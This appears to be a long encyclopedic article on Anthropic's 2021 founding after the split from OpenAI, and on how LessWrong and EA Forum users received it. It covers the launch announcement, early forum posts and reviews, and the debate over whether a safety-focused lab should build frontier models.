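# How rationalists and effective altruists received Anthropic's founding in 2021

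## The split from OpenAI and the launch of Anthropic

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco, best known for its Claude models. Its founders left OpenAI, the lab that later released ChatGPT, at the end of 2020 and launched the new company publicly in May 2021, with the stated aim of making large AI systems safer. They had friends, housemates and soon investors in two overlapping communities, the rationalists and the effective altruists, where many people had believed for years that advanced AI might end in catastrophe. Members of both communities disagreed about how to respond to a company that shared their fear but intended to build large models. Some funded it or joined it, and others refused. The dispute continues, and *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes an acrimonious split between Anthropic and the safety movement that helped create it.

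### The two communities

Rationalists, in this sense, are people who try to reason better and to hold each belief only as firmly as the evidence allows. Their main discussion site is LessWrong, which the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky started in 2009. Yudkowsky also co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI risk, and LessWrong users have discussed the subject from the beginning. Engineers train modern AI systems instead of writing their goals line by line, and the goals a system ends up with are hard to check. Rationalists worry that if a system became far more capable than people and had the wrong goals, people might have no way to stop it. They count this as an existential risk (x-risk), meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's potential. Few outsiders paid much attention at the time. Newton (2026), in *The AI safety vibe shift*,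 calls existential risk a former "fringe obsession of Bay Area rationalists".

Effective altruists, who try to find the most effective ways to do good, came to the same worry by comparing how much an extra dollar or year of work would achieve in different causes. AI risk looked promising because the possible loss was enormous and hardly anyone was working on it. The movement, whose main discussion site is the EA Forum, also had money, above all from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grant-maker funded chiefly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2019 Open Philanthropy was setting up a team to test whether such beliefs about AI risk held up. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, recalls the hypotheses being summarized as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad."

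People in both communities distinguish safety research from capabilities research, which is work that makes AI systems more powerful. The distinction can be hard to apply because somebody has to build a powerful model before anyone can study how it misbehaves.

Anthropic's founders already had ties to these communities. In 2016 Dario Amodei, then an AI researcher at Google, shared a group house in San Francisco with his sister Daniela and her fiancé Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, according to a March 2026 account by Keach Hagey and Berber Jin of The Wall Street Journal that To Vima republished. By the time Daniela Amodei went to work at OpenAI, she had married Karnofsky, who sat on OpenAI's board. So some of the writers who judged the new company on the two forums knew people behind it.

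### From GPT-3 to the departures

OpenAI started in 2015 as a non-profit lab, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in it in 2019. In May 2020 OpenAI introduced GPT-3, a language model that continues whatever text a user gives it. GPT-3 had more than a hundred times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as its predecessor, GPT-2, and most of its advantage came from that growth. Making AI models more capable by training them with more computing power, data and parameters is called scaling. Soon after introducing GPT-3, OpenAI launched its first commercial product, an interface through which other companies could send text to its models and pay for the replies.

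On 29 December 2020 OpenAI (2020) announced in an "organizational update" that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving after nearly five years. He had set the lab's research direction jointly with its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. He and "a handful of OpenAI colleagues" were planning a new project, which they said would "probably focus less on product development and more on research". OpenAI, by contrast, used the same update to put Mira Murati in charge of research, product and partnerships together, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, called safety a key part of her job.

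OpenAI named only Amodei among those who left. Anthropic counts seven co-founders in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which companies file before selling shares to the public.

| Co-founder | Work at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Vice president of research; earlier led the AI safety team |
| Daniela Amodei | Vice president of safety and policy |
| Tom Brown | Led the engineering of GPT-3 |
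| Jared Kaplan | Consultant; research on scaling laws |
| Sam McCandlish | Research on scaling laws |
| Chris Olah | Head of the interpretability team |
| Jack Clark | Policy director |

Scaling laws are formulas that predict how much a model improves as its makers add computing power, data and parameters. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained model.

Tom Henighan from the technical safety staff, Amanda Askell and Danny Hernandez from the policy team, and Benjamin Mann, Nicholas Joseph and Kamal Ndousse also left OpenAI for Anthropic. Hagey and Jin report that the two Amodeis and "nearly a dozen other employees" left within weeks.

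Only some of OpenAI's safety staff left for Anthropic. OpenAI's Reflection team, which worked mostly on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend, had seven members at the time of the split. As of 2022, none of them worked at Anthropic and four were still at OpenAI. The team's leader, Paul Christiano, had left to work independently. Those who did leave for Anthropic included Amodei, who had overseen safety work; Olah, who had run a separate safety-relevant team; and some engineers who had joined OpenAI because they cared about safety.

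Dario Amodei did both kinds of work. His website biography says that he led the development of GPT-2 and GPT-3 and co-invented reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method in which people compare a model's outputs and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. He has since argued that these were a single project. In a July 2025 podcast interview, summarised in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO talks about being labeled a doomer and his OpenAI departure*, he said that the feedback method did not work on models as small as GPT-1, so his group built larger ones to test it on.

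Amodei had reason to want larger models apart from any safety experiment, because he expected them to be smarter. In 2017, before GPT-1 existed, he wrote a 26-page internal essay called "Big Blob of Compute", in which he argued that machine intelligence is essentially a matter of scale. Kevin Roose mentions the essay in an article about the split, which The Atlantic published in September 2026 and the Chinese journalist 龙 summarises in *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*.

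### Reasons for the split

In December 2020, nobody publicly acknowledged a quarrel. Altman said he looked forward to "a collaborative relationship" with those leaving. OpenAI's press notice quoted Amodei's farewell to the staff, which said the two sides "share the same goal of safe artificial general intelligence". Because his former employer published it, the farewell is weak evidence of anyone's motives.

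The Financial Times published a less friendly account on the day of Anthropic's launch. Waters and Kruppa (2021), in *Rebel AI group raises record cash after machine learning schism*, traced the split to differences over OpenAI's direction after the Microsoft investment. They cited "two people familiar with the split", in a sentence that the researcher Matuschak copied into his notes, *Anthropic AI*. The phrase does not show which side the two people were on, and "direction" could refer to products, Microsoft's influence, safety, or who was in charge.

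The founders' early explanation was milder. In a recorded interview of 4 March 2022, which Matuschak also quotes, Dario Amodei said that his group had been betting on "scaling plus safety" inside a larger organisation and had concluded that it would be better to have an organisation wholly devoted to that bet. Daniela Amodei spoke of bringing the group together for focused research on steerable and reliable systems. Neither blamed Altman or Microsoft in those passages. This is the founders' account closest in time to their departure, and scaling is half of the plan it describes.

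By November 2023, the press usually gave commerce as the reason for the split. When OpenAI's board removed Altman and sounded out Amodei as a replacement, The Information attributed Amodei's earlier departure to a worry, shared by others, that OpenAI was commercialising too quickly.

Amodei has since become much blunter. In the July 2025 interview, which Fortune (2025) dates to the 30th, he said that he had stopped believing the people above him were sincere, and that technical disagreement had not driven him out. He had led the GPT-3 project, but those people decided on governance, safety studies and releases. He said it does not work to serve "someone whose motivations are not sincere, who's not an honest person". In a June 2026 Bloomberg interview, reported by Business Today (2026), he similarly said there was no point in arguing with people whose vision he did not share and whom he did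 not trust. These first-hand statements are hard to reconcile with the shared goal of December 2020. They are also recollections by the head of a company that now competes with OpenAI for customers and staff. They show how Amodei sees the split today, but it is harder to know how much of this he already thought in 2020.

Two long reconstructions from 2026 give more background, drawn mostly from unnamed people. Hagey and Jin add power and credit as motives, which the founders do not volunteer. By their account, Amodei resented being left out of a meeting with Barack Obama, felt that Altman played down his contributions, and fought to keep OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, off the language-model project. When Altman came to Amodei's house in late 2020 to ask him to stay, Amodei said he would have to report directly to the board and could not work with Brockman.

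Roose, who interviewed more than 150 people and obtained internal emails, gives some details of the dispute over Microsoft. OpenAI had promised in its charter to stop competing with a safer project that was ahead of it in building general AI, and to help that project instead. Amodei thought OpenAI would most likely keep this promise by letting the other project acquire it, so he wanted to be sure that Microsoft could not veto an acquisition. According to Roose, Altman told Amodei that Microsoft would not accept the term. On another occasion, Amodei asked for the list of customers approved to test GPT-3 and later, by his account, found a longer list that Altman had not mentioned.

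Both accounts also date the start of the trouble to well before Microsoft's investment. Hagey and Jin begin with a 2016 debate in the group house, where Amodei and Brockman disagreed about how much to tell the public about AI. Roose traces the rift to 2017, when OpenAI's leaders were discussing a plan to raise funds by offering governments rights to its future technology. Amodei objected that this would feed an arms race, and according to Hagey and Jin he considered resigning. OpenAI disputes this description of the plan. Its spokesperson told The Atlantic that the company briefly considered becoming an international project but never considered selling general AI to any country.

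The explanations for the split largely overlap. The argument over whether Microsoft could block an acquisition, for example, was about safety, commerce and whether to believe Altman. The early account of differences over direction therefore holds up reasonably well, although it leaves out almost all of the personal side. Very little of this was public in 2021. People on LessWrong and the EA Forum had a courteous notice from OpenAI, a later newspaper report with two anonymous sources, and whatever they heard from friends.

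They also would not have known how bitter the exit was. *好多瓜！Altman与Dario闹掰内幕给我看爽了* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, draws on Roose's article to describe the last staff meeting, where Clark typed "I love you all" into the chat and seven screens went dark. OpenAI had cut the leavers off, closed their email accounts and locked their laptops. Before that, the two sides had negotiated over how many employees Amodei could take, how long each side would refrain from poaching the other's staff, and whether the leavers could take research material with them. The leavers called these talks "The Divorce". While still at OpenAI, they had also been planning in a private chat group, where they discussed whom to recruit, where to find money and how many specialised chips they would need.

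### The announcement of 28 May 2021

Anthropic introduced itself with a short notice that it had raised $124 million in a Series A, its first announced funding round (Anthropic, 2021). Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led the round, and Moskovitz, James McClave, the Center for Emerging Risk Research and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt took part. Tallinn and Moskovitz were already major funders of work on AI risk.

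The company called itself "an AI safety and research company" and named three lines of work: making large models more reliable, developing tools to interpret them, and building human feedback more tightly into their development and use. It then listed its team's earlier work, without mentioning that much of it had taken place at OpenAI. Some of the items are plainly safety work, such as "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper on how AI systems can go wrong by accident. Two others are interpretability studies. GPT-3 and the scaling laws appear in the same list, not separated from the rest, so readers could find support in it both for the hope that Anthropic would be a safety lab and for the fear that it would be a second OpenAI.

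Anthropic said the money would pay for "computationally-intensive research to develop large-scale AI systems" that were steerable, interpretable and robust. It planned to build large systems as well as study them. Amodei, now chief executive, said the goal was to make research advances "that will let us build more capable, general, and reliable AI systems", and then deploy those systems "in a way that benefits people". He presented greater capability as an aim in its own right and listed it first.

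The promise to put research before products was looser than it may have sounded, because it was only a forecast for the near term. Amodei wrote that the company would "expect to concentrate on research in the immediate term". In December, the departing employees had similarly told OpenAI that their project would "probably" do less product work. Privately, Amodei had already allowed for a business. Hagey and Jin report that in a memo from his last weeks at OpenAI, he contrasted companies that sell products with companies that work for the public good, and recommended a mixture of 75 per cent public good and 25 per cent market. His public statement did not rule out selling access to Anthropic's models, even if some people felt betrayed when the company began doing so.

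Anthropic also said little about safeguards in the launch announcement. It did not mention extinction or catastrophe, the dangers that had brought several of its backers to the subject. It did not describe how the company would be governed, whereas in its 2026 share filing it explains at length that it is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' profit against a stated public purpose. Most importantly, Anthropic set no limit on capabilities, such as a model size it would decline to train or a test a model would have to pass before the company built a stronger one. It also did not promise to stay behind the frontier, the level of the most capable AI models at a given time, though some people later said they had understood that it would.

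## First reactions on LessWrong and the EA Forum

People on LessWrong and the EA Forum wrote little about Anthropic in its first year, and much of what they wrote focused on OpenAI or jobs. The earliest discussion started five months before the company's name was public.

### Counting the departures

On 29 December 2020, the day OpenAI announced Amodei's departure, Kokotajlo (2020) shared the news on LessWrong in *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI* and asked, "Anyone know what the new project is?" Nobody in the thread knew, and the closest answer came from the user catherio, who quoted OpenAI's one-sentence description of the project.

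Most of the 13 comments are about who else was leaving, which commenters had to piece together from social media. Neel Nanda had seen Jack Clark and Chris Olah announce their departures on Twitter. The user gwern linked to a Reddit discussion, and Nisan passed on gwern's report that four more people had left, including Tom Brown. Later, in February at the earliest, Nisan looked up LinkedIn profiles and found that Daniela Amodei, Nicholas Joseph and Amanda Askell had apparently left "in December, January, and February". The commenters also counted at least one person who was not going to Anthropic, Jacob Jackson, who had his own project.

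Seeing who had left made the user adamShimi "update towards OpenAI having more of a negative impact on AI risk". (Rationalists use "update" to mean changing a belief in response to evidence.) He did not explain why, but presumably he thought that if the people most worried about safety left, the rest would go on building powerful systems with fewer colleagues to restrain them. He was mainly unsure what Paul Christiano and his team would do. The user Ofer replied that Christiano had announced his own exit the day before, and adamShimi then wondered what alignment research was left at OpenAI. ESRogs pointed out that Jan Leike had recently joined OpenAI and would lead its alignment team.

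These commenters took the news as evidence about OpenAI, whose effect on AI risk LessWrong users had already been debating. A question posted in August 2020, which links to *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, was titled "Will OpenAI's work unintentionally increase existential risks related to AI?" Nobody in the December thread asked the same about the new project. Commenters knew almost nothing about it, and a research group with several well-known safety people would probably have seemed less worrying than OpenAI.

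Two comments came later than the rest. Once the company had a name, Nisan returned to note that 90 per cent of the people discussed in the thread now worked for Anthropic, "along with a few other ex-OpenAI safety people". Four years after the original post, the user Bird Concept called the thread interesting to return to.

### A quiet launch

Neither LessWrong nor the EA Forum seems to have had a thread about Anthropic's public launch on 28 May 2021. The earliest post that users have tagged *Anthropic (org)* on LessWrong dates from 22 December 2021, almost seven months after the launch. The EA Forum's *Anthropic* tag lists two posts from 2021, neither about the launch. Both lists are incomplete. They omit a hiring post from November 2021, for example, so they could also be missing a short thread about the launch, though somebody would probably have tagged a long one by now.

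The journalist Kelsey Piper wrote about the company on the day for Future Perfect, a section of the news site Vox that draws on effective altruist ideas. Piper (2021), in *Future perfect newsletter*, began by saying that researchers do not understand well how systems like OpenAI's work inside, a problem that could matter more as people start using them to steer policy or medical research. According to an AI-generated abstract of the newsletter, she described Anthropic as focused on tools for understanding AI systems and making them safer. She also reported that the company chose this work because it expected other AI researchers to adopt such tools more widely than the alternatives, which would let it do the most good.

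If the abstract is fair, a reader of Piper's newsletter could have thought that Anthropic mainly made tools for inspecting other people's models. In its own announcement, the company gave at least as much weight to building large systems. Matt Clifford, a start-up investor who read Piper's piece that week, noticed both emphases. In *TiB 167*, an issue of his newsletter Thoughts in Between, he called her account particularly good and Anthropic's approach promising. He was not surprised that Tallinn and Moskovitz had invested, given their association with effective altruism. He also saw Anthropic as a new competitor to DeepMind and OpenAI. It had become almost conventional wisdom, he wrote, that a start-up could not take them on in research on general AI, but Anthropic had "comparably big ambitions".

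The EA Forum also has a user-written wiki with an entry on Anthropic. Its edit history shows that in the earliest version, an editor called Pablo described Anthropic as "an AI safety and research company", which is the company's description of itself. Pablo also named the founders and main investors and gave the size of the funding round. He soon added sources, including Piper's newsletter and the Financial Times report on the "schism" at OpenAI, but did not mention the schism in the text. The entry is undated, but its first version mentions only the Series A, so Pablo probably wrote it before Anthropic's second round in April 2022. Encyclopedia entries should be neutral, and we can learn little from this one about what anybody thought, except that its editors saw no need to qualify the word "safety".

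### An employer to recommend

The warmest public response that year came from 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on how to do good with their careers and works closely with the effective altruism movement. In August 2021 its head of research, Rob Wiblin, released a long podcast interview, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*. Most of it is about interpretability. In his introduction, Wiblin suggested that listeners who found this hard going skip ahead more than two hours to hear about Anthropic, "the very exciting project Chris is helping to grow right now". He added that Anthropic was not only for AI researchers, and the interview covered the jobs it was trying to fill.

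Wiblin also put the main objection to Olah, which was that by working on the largest models, Anthropic "might also be accelerating progress towards larger and therefore more dangerous models". Olah had "a lot of sympathy for that concern" but thought that the most useful safety research needed such models and that other people would build them anyway. Wiblin answered that whether the company did more good than harm had to be partly an empirical question. He said it depended on how much Anthropic sped up the development of large models and how much safer it made them, and "one has to make a judgment call there".

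He did not state his own judgment, although he would hardly have sent listeners to the vacancies if he had thought the company harmful. The exchange shows that people who welcomed Anthropic knew of the risk within about two months of the launch. On the EA Forum, the post linking to the interview has 5 karma (the score that readers' votes produce) and no comments. This is little evidence of how the podcast's audience reacted, since most of them would have listened elsewhere, but nobody publicly took up Wiblin's question there. 80,000 Hours planned a second episode for the following week, *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, about Olah's career and how to approach people for work.

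In November Andy Jones, who worked at Anthropic, posted a recruiting appeal on both forums, *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers* (2021). He wrote that anyone who could write a pull request (a proposed change to shared code) for a major machine-learning library should apply to one of the groups doing empirical safety work. He listed Anthropic first and included the safety teams at DeepMind and OpenAI. One of the first people to reply on the EA Forum introduced themselves as a good software developer.

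Jones has since edited the post, and the stored copies mention Apollo Research, which did not exist in 2021. In the EA Forum version, Jones asks readers who know a great engineer to tell that person to apply to Anthropic, while in the LessWrong version, *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers* (2021), Jones asks them to send the engineer to any of the groups. Scott Alexander, whose blog Astral Codex Ten many rationalists read, quoted the list on 30 December 2021, when it still included the company Cohere, so his quotation is better evidence of the original wording. According to Scene Wiki's *Anthropic* page, a machine-made index of the blog, this was the first time Alexander mentioned Anthropic.

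Jones's appeal circulated for longer than most of the other posts. A career review of software engineering linked to it on the EA Forum in February 2022, and an "AI safety starter pack" did the same in March. Someone new to the field that spring could easily have first heard of Anthropic as a place to apply for a job.

### Larks's review

The closest thing to an independent assessment of Anthropic in 2021 was part of a review published on 23 December by a writer who uses the name Larks. Larks had reviewed AI safety organisations every year since 2016 to help donors choose between them, reading what each group had published that year and comparing it with the group's budget. The 2021 review takes more than an hour to read, but only a few sentences are about Anthropic.

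Larks called Anthropic a "highly safety aligned" firm founded by people who had left OpenAI's safety team. Larks thought it would probably not need or want donations, as a well-funded, for-profit start-up, but that it "could be a good place to work". Larks's review covered publications up to 30 November 2021, and Anthropic's first paper came out one day too late to be included. The only Anthropic work in the review was a paper recommending that governments learn to monitor AI development, which Jack Clark had written with Jess Whittlestone of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Larks reviewed it under Whittlestone's institution.

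Larks called the firm safety aligned without giving an argument. The judgment must have rested mostly on who the founders were, and perhaps on private knowledge. Larks's description of the founders also left out Dario Amodei's work on GPT-2 and GPT-3. A LessWrong commenter later objected to a similar description for the same reason, saying that people who hear that someone ran safety at a lab don't expect that person to have also run its main capabilities effort.

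The comment about jobs was less of a compliment than it looks in isolation, because Larks said much the same of OpenAI and DeepMind with more enthusiasm, calling each a potentially "excellent place to apply to work". Larks also saw a danger in speeding AI up, and in the same review described an OpenAI paper on a code-writing model as "rather like capacity-enhancing research". Larks had no Anthropic papers to read, and so could not make the same criticism of Anthropic's work.

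Larks questioned the split more closely in the section on OpenAI, writing that most of the lab's safety team had left in December 2020, mostly to start Anthropic, while Christiano left to start the Alignment Research Center. (This overstates how many of the safety staff followed Amodei, since nobody from the Reflection team did.) Larks described the exits as "ostensibly" unrelated and not due to any problem at OpenAI, but wrote that the stated motives "do not fully make sense to me" and asked, "why couldn't they do the safety work they want to within OpenAI?" It was a good question, and a year after the departures nobody had answered it in public. The founders later described mistrust and quarrels over control, which would have answered it.

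Larks also told readers to assume a possible conflict of interest with every organisation in the review. In earlier years Larks had held strict views on such conflicts and had few to declare, but by 2021 there were many, including some that Larks could not disclose.

### The first papers

Anthropic's first two papers came out in December 2021 and got more attention on the forums than the launch had. The first was about training a language model to be "helpful, honest and harmless", and Holden Karnofsky explained it on his blog soon afterwards. In the simplest method, Anthropic's researchers put 14 invented conversations in front of every question. The assistant behaved well in these conversations, and the model tended to continue in the same manner. Earlier work had found that larger models could be less truthful than small ones, because they were better at repeating popular misconceptions.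 Anthropic found this too, but the invented conversations removed the effect.

The second paper came out of Olah's research. The researchers worked out which mathematical operations a simplified language model used to choose the next word. One operation amounts to finding earlier places where the current word appeared and looking at what came next. People might have guessed that a model would do this, but the researchers located the operation inside the network.

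Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, introduced this second paper to LessWrong on 22 December. His post has 144 karma, about twice the score of the thread on Amodei's departure. Two days later a user called MadHatter posted "rough early thoughts" on extending the approach to another part of the network, and on 30 December Sam Ringer posted a summary of the first paper. Readers voted for these three posts but didn't discuss them much, leaving eight comments in total.

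Somebody from Anthropic also replied to Larks, whose review had admired OpenAI research that explained a network for recognising curves in images so thoroughly that the researchers could rebuild it from their own description. Larks wondered whether anyone could do the same for a language model. The commenter answered that Anthropic had released its first attempt the day before. Its researchers could not yet interpret individual neurons, but they could explain some "attention heads", the components a model uses to draw on earlier words in a text.

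Karnofsky praised the second paper most. He called the series it began "some of the most important work going on in AI research right now". He also told his readers that his wife had co-founded the company, so his praise is poor evidence of what disinterested people thought. Hubinger is not known to have declared any such tie, though he joined Anthropic about a year later. In a February 2022 post that got three comments, Owain Evans compared new large models from Anthropic and the two best-known labs, OpenAI and DeepMind, on a test of truthfulness he had helped design.

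Anthropic missed some publicity in early 2022 because Rohin Shah's Alignment Newsletter, which summarised new safety papers for much the same readers as LessWrong and the EA Forum, published nothing for months. Alignment Newsletter Podcast's *Alignment Newsletter #172* (2022), from July, is titled "Sorry for the long hiatus!"

### Why so few people argued about it

The table lists the main forum posts from the period. The karma scores include votes from later years, so they are only a rough guide to how people felt at the time.

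| Date | Forum | Post | Karma | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 Dec 2020 | LessWrong | Kokotajlo on Amodei's departure | 69 | 13 |
| 4 Aug 2021 | EA Forum | 80,000 Hours interview with Olah | 5 | 0 |
| 23 Nov 2021 | EA Forum | Jones's appeal to engineers (also on LessWrong, with 93 karma) | 98 | 13 |
| 22 Dec 2021 | LessWrong | Hubinger on the interpretability paper | 144 | 4 |
| 23 Dec 2021 | EA Forum | Larks's review | 176 | 18 |
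| 24 Dec 2021 | LessWrong | MadHatter's thoughts on interpretability | 12 | 3 |
| 30 Dec 2021 | LessWrong | Ringer's summary of the first paper | 85 | 1 |
| 26 Feb 2022 | LessWrong | Evans on truthfulness | 44 | 3 |

Most of these 55 comments are not about whether Anthropic was a good idea. For comparison, one EA Forum post in March 2025 accusing the company of playing down its connection to effective altruism drew 90 comments.

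This was partly because Anthropic gave people little to argue about. It had no product and published no papers for six months after its launch. It also did not ask small donors for money, and decisions about where to give prompted much of the EA Forum's writing about organisations. The clearest public criticism in 2021 came from Yudkowsky, who expressed his doubts in an invitation-only discussion that September. LessWrong later published the transcript.

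The people who knew the most about Anthropic probably discussed it in private. Many of them lived near the founders or worked with them, and some had invested. Larks's undisclosed conflicts suggest how hard it had become to find a well-informed reviewer with no ties. One LessWrong user, who had urged another to publish their impressions of Anthropic, later explained that they heard no second-hand accounts and could rely only on what people wrote online. This user's good opinion of the company had come from a few tweets by Yudkowsky, comments saying that OpenAI's most safety-conscious researchers had founded it, its website, its policy on publishing, and the names of its funders. Almost all of this was about who was involved or what the company said about itself.

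Such trust could also have made debate seem unnecessary. In February 2023 Joseph Miller posted *Dear Anthropic people, please don't release Claude* on the EA Forum, then deleted most of it. One commenter disliked the post but wanted somebody to write a more detailed one, because many newer people in AI safety seemed to have "positive feelings about Anthropic by default because of its association with EA". This was one person's impression two years after the founding, but it fits the dates of the forum's posts, since Miller's is the earliest on its Anthropic page whose title openly opposes something the company planned to do.

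## The case for welcoming a safety-focused lab that builds large models

The goodwill Anthropic enjoyed in its first year rested mostly on who had founded it, but its supporters also had an argument for building large models. Part of that argument was public by August 2021, when 80,000 Hours introduced Olah's interview by quoting the company's aim to "co-develop the latest safety techniques alongside scaling of large ML [machine learning] models". Dario and Daniela Amodei gave a longer version on 4 March 2022 in *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic*, a podcast interview with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on existential risk. In it, Dario Amodei described the bet on "scaling plus safety". The conversation was friendly and included an appeal for job applicants, so it is better evidence of what sympathetic listeners heard than of the founders' motives.

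Anthropic made this case most fully a year later, in *Core views on AI safety* (2023). By then the company had trained Claude and begun to deploy it. The essay isn't evidence of what anyone believed in 2021, but it fills gaps in the earlier interview.

The argument has four premises:

1. Other organisations will build powerful models whether or not people worried about existential risk take part.
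2. Researchers can study some important safety problems only on large models.
3. A lab run by worried people will do this research, and other labs will adopt its methods and standards.
4. These people achieve more together in one organisation than they would spread across several.

If all four are true, worried people who refuse to build large models give up valuable research and prevent very little. But a new lab could make dangerous systems arrive sooner, so the research has to be worth more than the time lost.

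### Models that others would build anyway

By March 2022, large models seemed to be coming whether or not Anthropic built them. Dario Amodei listed language models from OpenAI, DeepMind and Google, and thought there were others of similar size in China, South Korea and Israel. "It seems like everyone has one nowadays," he told the Future of Life Institute. He expected more because models improve so predictably with size that companies have a strong incentive to build bigger ones. Anthropic later said that the computing power used for the largest models had been growing tenfold a year, and that training one still cost far less than the Hubble Space Telescope.

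Some of this was the founders' own doing. Amodei's list began with GPT-3, which he said "we helped build." According to Anthropic, several of its founders had made the scaling laws precise in 2019 and then led the effort to train GPT-3, partly because of those results. The founders had therefore helped start the race, although other companies were also building large models by 2022. In late 2025, Carlsmith cited Amodei's work on the early GPT models as an example of how Anthropic's researchers had accelerated capabilities.

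The premise that large models "are coming anyway" also has to be about timing. If someone else would have built the same models two years later, the premise would be true, but the world would still have had two fewer years before they arrived because of Anthropic. A list of competitors doesn't answer this question about timing, which Wiblin had asked Olah in 2021.

Large models would not be coming anyway if governments or the labs themselves agreed to stop building them. Carlsmith thinks the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is that someone else may otherwise build it. He notes that people can abuse this justification when they just want to take part. He would like the world to make sure that nobody builds superintelligence until researchers understand much better how to do it safely. Without such an agreement, he doesn't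 think Anthropic should shut down alone, because some competitors seem determined to go ahead regardless. Carlsmith wrote this as he was about to join the company, but being a recruit gave him no reason to set such a strict condition for building superintelligence.

### Problems that appear only in large models

As a model grows, it gets steadily better at predicting the next word, but its other abilities can arrive much more suddenly. Amodei's best example was three-digit addition, which a model with five billion parameters always got wrong and one with a hundred billion got right 70 or 80 per cent of the time. Many people fear that AI will change abruptly as it approaches human ability, and Amodei thought researchers could use jumps like this one as a small-scale model of that danger.

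Daniela Amodei gave an example closer to dishonesty. A small model repeatedly asked a question it can't answer may ramble in different directions, while a larger one may give a plausible false answer and keep defending it. She stressed that the model doesn't intend to deceive. Still, someone who could study only small models would miss the larger model's more troubling behaviour.

Anthropic gave four reasons in 2023 for working with frontier models:

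- The most serious problems may arise only in systems close to human ability.
- Some safety methods need a capable model to work at all. In Constitutional AI, for instance, a model criticises and corrects its own answers according to written principles.
- Researchers need to find out how safety methods change as models grow.
- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, researchers will probably need large models to prove it.

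These are good reasons for somebody to study large models, but plenty of safety research doesn't require large models. Amodei said that academics could do some interpretability work with little or no access to them. Anthropic's own first interpretability paper examined tiny models with only one or two layers. According to Amodei, the pattern-copying mechanism that the researchers found there also turned up in large models. Researchers therefore needed large models only to check that the mechanism mattered, not to discover it.

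Building a large model is also different from building one of the largest. A lab that builds near the frontier needs to find problems that it could not study on last year's models. Amodei wanted Anthropic to work on models "reasonably close to state of the art" without racing ahead or building models far bigger than anybody else's. Anthropic argued in 2023 that vital work would slow dramatically if the most safety-conscious researchers saw only systems far behind the frontier.

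One LessWrong commenter on Anthropic's post of the essay drew the opposite conclusion from the arithmetic, arguing that if nobody can predict which abilities will appear at the next size, building a model that size is itself a dangerous experiment. The commenter suggested stopping to work out how new abilities had emerged between GPT-3 and GPT-4, and said there would be more reason to trust Anthropic with bigger models if it could explain and control the ones it already had.

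People who raise this objection accept that researchers need large models but ask why they need even larger ones. In 2022, Amodei answered partly by comparing large models to infrastructure such as a computing cluster or an office, which any organisation needs whatever its purpose. He said that whether the result is good or bad depends on what a lab does with them. This comparison doesn't fit well with his own example, because if a model can gain new abilities just by growing, making it bigger is riskier than renting a bigger office.

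### Influence on other labs

If a less careful company builds the first dangerous system, Anthropic's research will help only if that company uses it. The Amodeis knew this and did not claim one company could solve the whole problem. They hoped to set a good example and publish work that others would use. With their first interpretability paper, the researchers released about 15 hours of video lectures and some of their software. Amodei explained that few other groups were trying to reverse-engineer language models in this way, and that he did not want the field to depend on one team.

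He also hoped that good practice would eventually become law. He thought regulation worked best when it formalised practices that people in the field already found useful. Daniela Amodei had worked at the payments company Stripe, where she was "painfully aware" of the checks on a financial business, and she was amazed that AI had so few.

Publishing can also do harm, because a competitor can use the same paper to build a stronger model. Thomas and Eli raised this concern about Anthropic in *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, a 2022 LessWrong survey. Thomas, who wrote most of it, said that the company had thought hard about the trade-off but was probably publishing too much. In particular, he asked why its researchers couldn't share their scaling laws results privately with people working on safety. By 2023 Anthropic said that it generally did not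 publish capabilities research, which addresses part of his complaint. But it continued to publish safety research, and his objection covered some of that too.

Matuschak found the 2023 essay unpersuasive because it barely explained why other labs would pay attention to Anthropic's safety work or why Anthropic would resist its own incentives. He wrote that Anthropic's founders, funders and employees would all face strong pressure to accelerate, and that a company that expected to resist this pressure should explain how.

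Anthropic partly answered the first of these complaints by pointing out that some safety methods also make models more useful, which gives other developers a commercial reason to invest in them. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the obvious example. But a method that helps a company sell its models also helps pay for bigger ones. The essay acknowledged a debate about whether the feedback method really counted as safety research, and maintained that it did. Both sides have a point, and the methods that spread most easily between companies will often be the ones that speed up their work.

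The Amodeis told the Future of Life Institute that Anthropic was a public benefit corporation. If it held back a model it thought unsafe, Daniela Amodei said, shareholders could not successfully complain that it had given up profit. She also said the structure had little bearing on most decisions about products and revenue, and Dario Amodei thought its more important function might be to tell investors and employees what to expect. The structure protects managers who want to be careful but does little to restrain those who don't, so the hope that Anthropic would be a good influence still depended on trust in the people running it.

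### Were the founders OpenAI's safety leaders?

People who trusted Anthropic often described its founders as OpenAI's former safety team, as Larks did. LessWrong commenters later argued over the similar claim that the founders had led safety and policy efforts at OpenAI.

One commenter called the claim that Dario Amodei had led safety efforts "misleading at best", because he had led the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, two of the most important advances in AI capabilities. Another replied that the claim was true whatever else Amodei had done, and that he was an author of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". The response was that giving only his job title hid his capabilities work of the previous two years.

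Amodei's LinkedIn profile, which one commenter consulted, contains evidence for both sides. He led the safety team from 2016 to 2018, then ran research, including the work on the two models, until he left. The commenter thought GPT-3 was a failure of judgement and a bad sign about Amodei's commitment to alignment, but added that he still seemed to have been leading some teams that worked on safety.

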